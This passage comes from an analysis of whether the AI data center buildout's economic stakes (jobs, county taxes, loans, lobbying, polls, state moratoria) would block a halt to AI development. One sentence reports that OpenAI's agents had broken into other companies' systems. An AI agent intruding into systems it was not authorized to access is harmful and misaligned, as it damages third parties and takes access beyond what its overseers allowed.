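Stopping construction would probably slow the economy without causing a recession, unless it set off a much larger crash. Stopping "all AI data centers" might also mean switching off the ones already running, which would be far more disruptive than the moratorium Sanders supports.

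He also blames one group for a loss that would fall partly on another, since people who never invested in AI would lose their jobs in a recession. He could say instead that the danger from AI is worse than a recession, and that the government would look after those who lost work. Still, his reply is some evidence against the strong form of the lock-in claim, because he is a prominent politician who heard the most frightening version of the economic argument and did not back down.

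Lawmakers with less firm views may respond differently. Bove cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sacks, while still in office, warned technology leaders and members of Congress how much slowing AI would hurt growth. Such a warning can make a halt harder to support politically even when it exaggerates the economic damage, because few members of Congress will check whether an adviser has subtracted imports from AI's contribution to growth.

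### Backstops and bailouts

If officials believe that a collapse in AI investment would cause a recession, they have a reason to use public money to prevent the collapse. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. Under such a guarantee, the Treasury would repay lenders if OpenAI couldn't. After an outcry, Friar wrote that the company was not seeking a backstop, and Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers.

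Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other developers would take the place of any that failed. When he warned of recession later that month, some people took it as an argument for a bailout, which he said "puzzled" him. His two positions are compatible if only one company gets into trouble, but they are harder to reconcile if several do at once, since by his own account that would threaten the whole economy. Lenders who suspect that the government would then bail the companies out will lend at lower rates today, and companies will build more.

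If the federal government explicitly guaranteed data center loans, a halt could cost it money. For example, if the Treasury guaranteed $100 billion of these loans, a training ban drove the borrowers into default, and lenders recovered half of their money, the government would have to cover the other $50 billion. Without the guarantee, the lenders would take that loss, though they might lobby harder against the ban.

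Some critics want Congress to decide how to respond to a crash before one happens. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (2026), Sherer's report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University, suggests that Congress restrict the riskiest financing and turn stranded data centers into a publicly owned cloud. Under its proposal, the government would also pay for AI research that companies had stopped funding.

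A public cloud could make a halt easier to enforce, because officials would directly control what runs on the chips and could refuse to train more capable models there. But agencies, universities and start-ups would come to rely on it, and some of them would want better models, which could give them a reason to oppose a halt.

Bivens distinguishes between rescuing a company and keeping credit flowing. He thinks the Fed was sensible in 2008 to lend broadly to companies that had suddenly lost access to short-term loans, but that the rescue of the large banks was too generous. Applying this distinction after a halt would mean lending freely to sound businesses caught in a panic and letting the owners of failed AI companies lose their money.

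### If the crash comes first

A halt might not come during a boom. If the market had already crashed, most of the economic loss from a halt would already have happened. For example, if a crash had cut AI investment from 3 percent of GDP to 1 percent, and 60 percent of that investment went on imports, ending what remained would remove 0.4 percent of GDP instead of 1.2 percent. Share prices would also have less far to fall, and chips would already be worth less to their owners.

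A crash could still make a halt harder politically. With unemployment already rising, a president would hesitate to close down anything, and companies could cite the recession when asking for help. The US let telecommunications companies go bankrupt in 2001 and 2002, but it rescued the banks in 2008, when their failure threatened everyone else's credit. On that evidence, a crash that hurt only shareholders would make a halt easier, while one that reached banks and insurers would bring pressure for a rescue. The growing use of debt has made the second kind more likely. The government also treats AI as a matter of national security, so it might rescue a developer or chipmaker whose failure posed no threat to the financial system.

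A rescue wouldn't have to protect AI development. When the US government bailed out General Motors in 2009, it forced out the chief executive and took about 60 percent of the company. A government rescuing an AI developer could require it to stop training models as a condition of the money. The government would have the most bargaining power before it paid, but it would also be in the greatest hurry then.

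## Who depends on the buildout, and would they all oppose a halt?

The groups that depend on the buildout want different things from it. Electricians need construction work, but they could be wiring a hospital instead of a data center. Counties need servers they can tax, regardless of what runs on them. Chip designers need customers who keep wanting better chips. A data center moratorium would therefore face different opponents than a training ban.

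| Group | What it mainly defends | Under a data center moratorium | Under a training ban that allows inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building trades and contractors | New construction | Lose work quickly | Lose work only if companies build less |
| Counties with many data centers | Taxes on buildings and servers | Keep most revenue, lose growth | Lose revenue if owners stop replacing chips |
| Regulated utilities | Growing demand for power | Lose future plants | Depends on how busy the data centers stay |
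| Makers of transformers and turbines | New orders | Lose some orders, with other buyers waiting | Much the same, if construction slows |
| Chip designers | Construction and better AI | Lose some sales | Probably lose more |
| Owners of finished data centers | High rents | May gain | May lose their AI developer tenants |
| AI developers | Better AI | Pay more for computing | Save on training, lose expected growth |

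### Builders

Data center construction was running at $59.3 billion a year in May 2026, up 23 percent in a year, according to AGC's *Data Centers*, a page from a national contractors' association. That was about 8 percent of private nonresidential construction. Bisnow's *Data Centers, Immigration Action Add To Construction Labor Shortage* gives another trade group's estimate that $1 billion of construction spending creates about 3,450 jobs. Together the two figures imply

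59.3 × 3,450 ≈ 205,000 jobs

or 2.5 percent of the 8.33 million construction jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in June. This is a rough number. Data centers contain a lot of expensive equipment, which lowers the number of jobs per dollar, but the estimate also leaves out the power plants.

Some union branches depend on data centers far more than the national share suggests. Levy (2026) reports in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* that data centers account for at least 40 percent of the hours worked by building trades members in central Ohio, and at least half for an electricians' local in the Washington area. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania had recruited no apprentices for four years but is now assembling a class of more than 200, largely because data centers need power plants.

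Construction jobs at any one site are short. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that a typical data center building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, with up to about 1,500 workers on site at the peak, and then employs about 50 people. Fortune (2025) reported that work that normally takes a couple of years was sometimes finished in six months. If a site averages 1,000 workers over 15 months, construction provides 1,250 worker-years of employment, which the 50 permanent jobs would take 25 years to match.

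Construction unions have little reason to care about a data center once it is open, because their members need new ones to build. A construction moratorium would hurt them almost immediately, while a training ban would hurt them only to the extent that companies stopped building.

Whether construction workers could accept a halt depends on what else there is to build. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that data centers have made skilled workers scarce and raised the cost of homes and other buildings. Some electricians would therefore find other work. But Seattle DJC's *Data center demands are adding pressure to a tight construction labor market* reports that the rest of the construction market is cooling, and workers who see no other jobs will fight a halt harder. The head of the national building trades federation credits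 the unions' growth partly to chip factories, battery plants and grid projects that the Biden administration subsidized. A government could subsidize that kind of work again alongside a halt.

Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, defends its alliance with the technology companies by arguing that, without union support, "the data centers would still be getting built". That is a good reason for a union not to boycott the work, but it isn't a reason to oppose a government ban, which would stop construction. Still, Levy finds unions repeating the industry's argument that the country is in a race with China for AI superiority, which is a defense of AI progress itself.

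Unions outside construction see AI mostly as a threat. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) describes the Teamsters' campaign to keep a human "safety operator" in driverless trucks and taxis, and the AFL-CIO's push for state limits on AI that monitors workers or makes health care decisions. These campaigns concern how employers use AI, so unions could win all of them without slowing the development of better models. In *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (Portside, 2026), the labor organizer Stephen Lerner wants unions to oppose the data centers too.

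### What Loudoun County would lose

Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, expects about $1.3 billion in tax from data centers this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a summary by the civic group Loudoun Coalition, puts data centers' share of local taxes in the county's 2027 budget at 45 percent, and their share of the increase in those taxes at 69 percent. The county's economic development office gave a figure of 38 percent in 2025, but that was a share of the whole general fund.

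Homeowners benefit directly. Rizer (2025), in *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*, a presentation from that office, shows the property tax rate falling from $1.285 per $100 of value in the 2012 budget year to $0.805 in 2026. On the average home, assessed at $735,800, the difference is $3,531 a year. Data centers probably didn't produce all of that saving, because a county can cut its rate and still collect the same money when house prices rise, and the calculation applies the old rate to today's prices.

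The most fragile part of the revenue is the tax on servers and other equipment. Loudoun charges $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, as the local newspaper Blue Ridge Leader reports, about five times its rate on real estate. Servers lose value quickly, so the revenue lasts only if companies keep buying new ones. Suppose a county assesses servers at 50 percent of their cost in the first year, then at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, after which the owner scraps them. If companies buy $1 billion of servers every year, the county always has $1.5 billion to tax and collects $62 million. Then they stop buying:

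| Years after purchases stop | Assessed value | Tax at $4.15 per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.5bn | $62m |
| 1 | $1.0bn | $42m |
| 2 | $0.6bn | $25m |
| 3 | $0.3bn | $12m |

Loudoun has already experienced a milder version of this. According to Data Center Dynamics, the county once overestimated its revenue because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly due to grid problems. It then considered setting aside more than $70 million against such dips. That amount would cover about three weeks of this year's data center revenue.

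A training ban would not necessarily stop the upgrades. According to Rizer's presentation, training tends to go to giant campuses with plentiful power, while inference is done closer to users. Loudoun is next to a large city and had a big data center industry long before the AI boom, so a training ban would probably hurt it less than a rural county with one enormous campus.

The county is also preparing for the buildout to end. The Loudoun Coalition's summary lists halting the rise in dependence on data center taxes as an aim, and describes using "excess" data center revenue instead of new borrowing to pay for roads and schools. Local taxes now cover $1.25 billion of the six-year construction plan, up from $903 million two years earlier, while borrowing has hardly grown. That makes a later halt easier to bear, because finished schools won't need future data center taxes to pay for their construction.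 But the same budget also added 234 staff positions and cut the tax on vehicles, and residents would notice if the county reversed those changes.

Stafford County, farther south, is more exposed to a moratorium than Loudoun, which would keep the servers it already taxes. Stafford is counting on data centers that may not have been built yet. The county expects them to supply $74.2 million of the $163.6 million growth in its general fund over five years, according to FXBG Advance's *A First Look at Potential Fiscal Impact of Data Centers*.

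A government that depends on the industry may still raise its taxes. Neighboring Prince William County raised its tax rate on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50, according to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, and used the money to ease the burden on residents. The county can demand more once the servers are in place, as the "obsolescing bargain" predicts.

Virginia's interest differs from its counties' because the state gives up sales tax on data center equipment, while the counties collect the property tax. In June 2026 the state introduced a tax on data centers' electricity but kept the sales tax exemption, which is worth over a billion dollars (Taylor 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). The new tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a data center drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would owe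 about $9.6 million a year. Howard, who heads Loudoun County's chamber of commerce, called the tax a "troubling message" to employers. But even in Loudoun, the county that gains most from data centers, a supervisor, Laura TeKrony, wants the state to phase out the exemption, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*.

### Suppliers

Utilities profit from building plants and lines, so they have their own reason to want demand to grow. The makers of transformers and switchgear have less to lose from a halt. Buyers of some large equipment now wait up to four years, and many are utilities that would take a canceled data center's place in the queue.

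Chip designers can't redirect their sales so easily. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, about 90 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from data centers. At a San Francisco conference where Amodei argued for slowing AI development, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against it and told the industry to "run as fast as you can", according to an account quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia could still sell chips for inference under a training ban, but it would lose customers who replace working chips only to train a better model than their rivals'.

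Lenders care mainly about being repaid. A bank with a loan on a finished data center could accept a moratorium on new construction, which would protect the building from new competitors, but it would oppose an order to close the building.

### How stakes become influence

In September 2026, five building trades unions joined OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and its data center operator QTS in a group called the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the group will start in seven states, including Texas, Georgia and Ohio. The group offers to help state and local officials write standards for data centers and hopes to avoid moratoriums in return.

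The unions provide local people willing to argue for a data center at council meetings, which is support the industry can't easily buy. They have also lobbied at the state level, and Levy lists campaigns against a moratorium in Maine (which the governor vetoed), proposed standards in Illinois, and ending Virginia's sales tax exemption. The Wall Street Journal reports that unions and trade groups have threatened to withhold support from candidates who oppose data center projects. A Democrat in a close race would take that threat seriously, since the same unions supply money and volunteers.

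The constituencies also help each other. *Data Centers Can Strengthen Local Budgets & Economies*, a campaign sheet from UA Get Involved, says Loudoun receives about $26 in tax for every $1 it spends on services to data centers. The ratio leaves out the state's lost sales tax and any effect on electricity bills.

Technology companies have large lobbying budgets. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals are a poor measure of support for the buildout, because companies like Meta also lobby on privacy, competition law and children's safety.

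Election money is easier to connect to AI policy. Leading the Future, a political action committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. So the committee defends AI development, unlike the American Infrastructure Alliance, which defends construction. Anthropic put $20 million into a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI regulation.

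These groups' record in the 2026 elections is mixed. In the Illinois primaries in March, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Counting wins would exaggerate the money's effect, since a committee can improve its record by backing favorites. Democrats also attacked Republicans over data centers in the autumn campaign despite the spending. But the industry has spent only a small fraction of what it could, since at this year's rate the four largest hyperscalers make $100 million of capital expenditure about every 70 minutes.

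### A pause as a bargaining chip

Two economic advisers to past Democratic administrations have proposed using a data center moratorium to get a better deal from the industry. Jared Bernstein chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ron Bloom helped lead President Obama's rescue of the car industry. Bernstein and Bloom (2026), in *The Data Center Pause We Need*, would use the time to negotiate three things:

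1. Project labor agreements, which set wages and work rules for everyone on a site before construction starts. The unions promise not to strike, and the developer gets trained workers.
2. Enforceable community benefits agreements, with cheaper electricity and water for residents, money for schools and roads, local hiring, penalties for developers that break the terms, and an independent local body to monitor compliance.
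3. A longer effort to make more of the equipment in the United States, from transformers to assembled servers.

They expect spending on materials and equipment for the buildings to exceed $1 trillion over ten years, and spending on chips and servers to add perhaps another $3 trillion. More than 95 percent of the servers are now imported. These totals look low, because the four big hyperscalers would spend $5 trillion in under seven years at their current rate, although part of that goes abroad.

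The proposal would please the unions and would probably calm much of the local opposition. In a poll paid for by the American Infrastructure Alliance, 67 percent of Ohioans viewed data centers unfavorably, but opinion reversed when data centers promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. The Alliance has an interest in that result, and people may not believe the same promises from a real company. Even so, the poll suggests that many opponents would accept data centers in exchange for these benefits.

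Some parts of the deal would deepen dependence on AI more than others. Labor agreements would deepen it only slightly, since each one ends with its project. The effect of community benefits depends on when the developer pays for them. A school funded at the start survives a halt, but a yearly discount on electricity ends when the developer leaves, and every household that receives it becomes a supporter of the data center.

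Domestic manufacturing would create the most lasting dependence, because factories stay open for decades and employ people in many congressional districts. It would also raise the economic cost of stopping. In the earlier example, where AI investment is 3 percent of GDP, lowering the import share from 60 to 40 percent would raise the direct loss from 1.2 percent of GDP to

3 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.8 percent

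Transformer factories would worry less than server factories, as the grid needs transformers with or without AI.

Bernstein and Bloom want the deal to come with comprehensive rules on AI safety, though they don't propose a halt to AI. They recognize that opposition to data centers is partly a proxy for a fight over AI itself. But if the unions and towns get their agreements first, a moratorium no longer gives anyone leverage over safety, and its former supporters have something to lose. Lawmakers who want to keep a halt possible could pass the safety rules first, and require developers to pay community benefits up front and fund wages for workers whose projects the government stops.

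Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) similarly argues that construction unions are well placed to demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits. They can do that only while the companies need them, so they have reason to bargain before the boom ends.

### Would some investors gain?

So far, the owners of capital have mostly appeared as opponents of a halt, but some of them could profit from limits on AI in two ways.

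A moratorium could raise the profits of existing data centers by making computing scarcer. Rents for H100 chips rose by 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, when supply was short. Suppose a data center rents out computing for $10 billion a year and spends $4 billion on power, staff and other running costs. If a moratorium pushed rents up by 20 percent, its operating profit would rise by a third, from $6 billion to $8 billion, without any new investment.

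Blackstone is paying for a campaign against moratoriums, even though it owns many finished data centers through QTS and should benefit from a ban on new ones. Presumably it expects to earn more from the data centers it has yet to build. This suggests that the benefit of a ban to existing data centers matters less to large owners than it might seem. Owners with no plans to expand are more likely to benefit overall, but none has organized a campaign for a moratorium.

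The other gain would go to AI developers, who could stop spending money to keep up with each other. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year from customers, spend $6 billion on training, and keep $4 billion. If only one stops training and loses $8 billion in sales to its rival, it keeps only $2 billion. If both stop, neither loses customers, and each keeps $10 billion. But either could then make $12 billion by secretly resuming and taking $8 billion in sales from the other, so neither can trust a private agreement. A government that enforced the stop would solve this problem.

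OpenAI's actual finances in 2024 were similar. Its revenue of about $3.7 billion would have covered its estimated $2 billion of computing for inference but not the $5 billion for research and training. It also had salaries and other costs to pay.

This argument has three weaknesses. Developers have signed long contracts for computing and would still owe the money if they stopped training. Their share prices depend on growth, which a long halt would reduce. And a ban above a fixed threshold would let weaker developers catch up to it, so everyone would end up selling much the same product and prices would fall. The leaders would gain most from a short slowdown that also held back weaker developers.

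### The suspicion of September 2026

Critics accused the companies of wanting something close to this when Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, 2026, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to the South Korean news site iNews24, David Sacks said that nobody should pretend the motive was altruistic, and that companies which thought superintelligence dangerous could simply agree not to build it. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press reported that Michael Burry dismissed the calls as hype to hide slowing growth. From the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the real reason could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money, and described their cooperation as "cartelization".

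EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* describes how the leading companies might benefit from a slowdown. They could earn back what their existing models cost, raise safety standards to levels small rivals can't afford, and put off stricter laws such as Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. A slowdown would also give them a respectable explanation if their models stopped improving. A columnist quoted in Tangermann's *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?* (2026) said it could also help OpenAI save cash on research.

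OpenAI's stock market listing provides the best specific evidence. Altman postponed it in September, citing safety, but the New York Times had reported in June that the company was already considering a delay because of its valuation. The two reasons may both have been true, but safety was the more flattering one to give.

Burry's version is the weakest. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the quarter that ended that month, and Microsoft could not meet demand, which is hard to reconcile with an industry hiding a slump. The claim that a slowdown saves money is much better supported, because training is expensive.

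The companies' defenders can point out that the danger was real. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, and more than 1,000 AI company employees signed their letter on pacing in July, well before their bosses spoke up. Anthropic also announced its 14-day wait and its pretraining delay after it went public, when it had much less need to save cash. These two steps are only modest evidence of sincerity, because neither costs very much.

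Sacks's suggestion that the companies agree among themselves faces a legal problem as well as a problem of trust. Within days of the September statements, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that an agreement to slow development broke antitrust law (Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026)). A company that wanted to slow down would therefore ask the government to require it of everyone, whether its motive was safety or saving money. These motives would be easier to tell apart if Congress offered the companies a limit that was expensive to obey, such as a ban on training that lasted for years and left their computing contracts in force.

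## Has opposition to data centers outgrown support, and do elections change policy?

By mid-2026, more than twice as many Americans opposed a nearby data center as supported one. In a June Economist/YouGov poll, 60 percent opposed a new data center in their community and 24 percent supported one (Draeger 2026, *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*). In Heatmap's polls, the share opposed to one nearby has risen from 42 percent to 71 percent. The share was even higher in Heatmap's August 2026 poll of 2,045 registered voters, which TechRadar describes.

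Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose 12 points in four months, according to two 2026 surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In a Gallup poll reported by Pluribus News, opposition to data centers was higher than peak opposition to nuclear power plants, which was 63 percent in 2001.

| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Opposed |
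|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Survey ending in March | New data centers in your area | 49% |
| Gallup | Published in May | Data centers in your area | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov | June | A new data center in your community | 60% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | About four months after its first survey | New data centers in your area | 61% |
| Heatmap | August | A data center near your community | 75% |
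| Pew | September | Wanting a new data center in your community | About 60% would not |

These polls can't be read as a single trend because Heatmap interviewed registered voters, while Annenberg's results describe all Americans. Polls also differ in how easily people can say they are unsure, and 16 percent of respondents in the YouGov poll neither supported nor opposed a data center. The rise in opposition within one pollster's results is therefore better evidence of a change in opinion than the gap between two pollsters' results.

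These questions all concern the respondent's own area, and people often reject locally what they accept elsewhere, but opposition now extends beyond local projects. Draeger reports that a plurality of Americans want the country to stop building data centers. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 71 percent of respondents in an October Bowling Green State University poll in Ohio favored a temporary statewide ban on new construction.

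Annenberg found that majorities of Democrats (69 percent), Republicans (54 percent) and independents (53 percent) opposed local data centers. In Heatmap's polls, the share of voters who would strongly support a local data center fell from 13 percent to 4 percent in a year.

People see some benefits from data centers. Pew Research Center (2026) first asked about them in January, in a survey of 8,512 adults. *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* shows that 25 percent thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs and 15 percent thought they were mostly bad. For local tax revenue, the figures were 23 percent good and 12 percent bad. But 38 percent thought data centers were bad for home energy costs and only 6 percent thought they were good. For the environment, the figures were 39 percent bad and 4 percent good.

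More publicity doesn't seem to help the industry. In Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative*, 67 percent of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were mostly bad for energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard only a little. People who already dislike data centers may read more about them. Still, the lock-in claim implies that a large construction program gains support as it grows, but this one has mostly drawn opposition from the general public.

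### Blocked, delayed and canceled

Liu and colleagues report that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 106 data centers in the first half of 2026, worth about $198 billion in planned investment. The count comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. Because it includes delayed projects, developers may still spend some of the $198 billion.

The total may also count the cost of some projects twice. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists 75 projects worth about $130 billion for the first quarter, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) lists 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second. The dollar figures add up to exactly $198 billion, but the projects add up to 120, not 106. Some projects probably appear in both quarters, for example because a town delayed them in March and rejected them in May.

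Early in 2026, most of the affected projects were delayed, not canceled. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that the research firm Sightline had nine canceled projects in its database. Fortune (2026) reports more than 20 cancellations in the first quarter, compared with 25 in all of 2025 and six in 2024. Data Center Watch counted 75 affected projects in the same quarter, which suggests that a little over 25% were canceled and the rest delayed, although the two counts may not cover the same projects.

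Cancellations then accelerated. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts at least $260 billion of investment canceled between January and September after sustained local opposition, half of it in the third quarter. About half of the projects that faced local opposition in 2026 were canceled. Heatmap surveys officials, regulatory filings and local news, and considers its total an undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

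Relae, a climate company that runs its own tracker, counted 16 cancellations worth $64 billion in the same third quarter, up from seven cancellations a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of the projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Heatmap's dollar figure for the quarter is about twice as high, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though both trackers show it growing.

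A cancellation also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of data centers built. Developers often apply in several places for a single data center, as the inflated power requests in Texas and Ohio suggest, and they can drop the site with the strongest local opposition. A developer that withdraws from one county can also apply in another. A tally of cancellations doesn't track each company's next application, so it can't show how many projects moved.

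Local objections do not always stop projects. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began weeks later. Some developers have gone to court to revive blocked projects, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. Uko (2026) notes in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* that total investment kept rising while opponents blocked projects.

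Opponents are better organized than they were a year ago. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, according to Data Center Watch's count, cited in Fortune (2026). Some communities adopt moratoria before any developer proposes a data center. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, describes a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, which had received no proposal, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found that most local moratoria are milder, pausing development while officials write standards for it.

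### The November ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and all but one went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Liu and colleagues count at least 17 total bans among the measures that passed.

The rest were narrower. Trapnell lists four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Sunbury, that banned only data centers using more than 25 megawatts. That limit excludes large AI campuses, which typically need 100 megawatts or more, but allows small data centers that serve local businesses. Some of the Illinois questions were advisory, so officials can ignore the results.

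The record of 40 out of 41 overstates how heavily the country as a whole would vote against data centers. These measures reach the ballot mainly in places where somebody already objects strongly enough to put them there.

The measures are land-use laws, and voters had local reasons to pass them. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributes the results to concern about electricity costs, land use and local control. AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) interprets them as bipartisan anger over the AI boom. The ballot questions did not cover AI models, so they can't be used to test either interpretation.

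It is harder to tell whether data centers decided any races for office. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after making them central to his campaign, and New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, won reelection after calling for a moratorium. But 2026 was a good year for Democrats in general. They won the race for Texas agriculture commissioner for the first time in 40 years, so their candidate for governor there might have won without mentioning data centers. In rural counties, local data centers had a mixed effect, according to the planning news site Planetizen's summary of a Daily Yonder article. Data Center Watch had written in September that there was "limited evidence" that the issue consistently decides elections.

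### New York's pause

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, signed the first statewide data center moratorium, which lasts one year. She did so by executive order, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). The legislature had passed its own one-year pause, which she had not signed. A governor can withdraw an executive order alone, but repealing a statute would have required another vote of the legislature.

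The order covers only new hyperscale data centers, not smaller projects or data centers already running, so companies can keep training AI models in the state.

In the following months the state published new guidelines on data center development, which suggests that Hochul's administration was preparing to let construction resume under stricter terms. The industry worried more that other states would copy the pause. One lobbyist told Long and Webb that if a state as large as New York can pause permits, developers have to assume it could happen anywhere.

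Other governors were slow to follow, and by August cities and counties had acted ahead of them. Then Governor Tina Kotek of Oregon, also a Democrat, paused data center permits. Her pause produced the kind of resistance the lock-in claim predicts. The city of Umatilla, which has more than 20 data centers running or under development, declared a state of emergency over the tax revenue it might lose. Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) reports that five of the six council members voted for the declaration, demanding that Kotek reconsider and authorizing legal action.

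City staff told the council that Umatilla's reserves were healthy. Existing data centers would keep paying tax, but the pause threatened a bond for a new police station and the city's longer-term plans, so the council was defending money it expected from future growth. A town can come to depend on revenue from data centers that haven't been built, and a halt to expansion would face the same objection even if existing servers kept running.

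### Texas before and after the election

Texas shows that a moratorium can have little effect when the governor does not want it. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered a pause on grid connections and an audit of data center projects. In September he announced a moratorium on approving them, saying that "Texans must come first". By then, developers had asked to connect 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand.

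A state permit system kept issuing approvals automatically for a month after the moratorium was announced, according to Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*. Officials then suspended the permits of 17 data centers while the grid operator investigated them.

Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the moratorium "a scam" that he would probably lift right after the election. She promised to impose her own immediately and keep it until the legislature could pass permanent protections. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, writes that data centers were prominent in Democratic campaigns all the way down the Texas ballot. James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wanted to end the sales tax exemption for data centers, which may cost the state as much as $3.3 billion.

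Hinojosa won on November 3. Two weeks later the state's environmental agency was issuing permits again because Abbott's office had directed it to. The agency soon approved a $24 billion SpaceX data center in the Rio Grande Valley, with 35 gas turbines to supply about 750 megawatts.

Hinojosa does not take office until January, so developers have roughly two months to obtain permits. She could refuse new applications on her first day, but to stop the SpaceX project she would have to challenge a permit the state has already granted to a company that has started spending because of it. Abbott has therefore greatly limited her choices by granting permits after he lost the election, and the billions already invested played no part in this.

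The Texas legislature also convenes in January for 140 days, so her moratorium might need to last only until summer. If lawmakers agree on rules for water, power and noise, she will have kept her promise and the state will resume approving data centers.

### Does it matter who governs in Washington?

The permitting law of December 2026 is the best evidence that both parties will support the buildout. A Republican president signed it, and a Democratic senator, Martin Heinrich, was among its sponsors. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held at most 53 seats, so the bill needed at least seven votes from the Democratic side. It got them a month after Democratic candidates had campaigned against data centers.

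Democrats obtained protection for wind and solar permits and a rule that large data centers pay for their own grid upgrades, so their votes for the law were not simply votes for data centers. The vote is also a poor guide to what members elected in November will do, because the outgoing Congress passed the law.

Support for a national data center moratorium was weak until the autumn. Earlier in the year, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one. In June, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, surprised colleagues by endorsing the idea. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) found that it gained little support, and Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, did not back it. Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, objected that a blanket pause would hand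 AI over to China. Most Republicans preferred voluntary promises from technology companies to protect household electricity bills, although Representative Nancy Mace supported a pause in her own state, South Carolina.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a different kind of bill. It counts as a halt because it would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Sanders has now backed a bill of each kind. Krueger writes that many people dismissed the September bill as a gesture.

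After the midterms, more Democrats joined the calls for a pause. Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, was among those who urged a national moratorium on new data centers. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted a pause on advanced AI development at the top of the party's agenda on day one. On December 6, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, data center construction and sales of powerful chips to China. Popli (2026) reports in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* that she also wants a joint committee of Congress on AI safety, modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Sanders has long stood to the left of his colleagues, but Slotkin makes her case on national security grounds, which is more likely to persuade members who worry about China.

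Promises and proposals still far outnumber enacted limits:

| Measure | What it targets | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's one-year moratorium | New hyperscale data centers | In force, by executive order |
| Oregon's permit pause | New data centers | Announced and in force, with a legal threat from Umatilla |
| Local measures passed in November | Mostly new or large data centers | Passed, though some are advisory |
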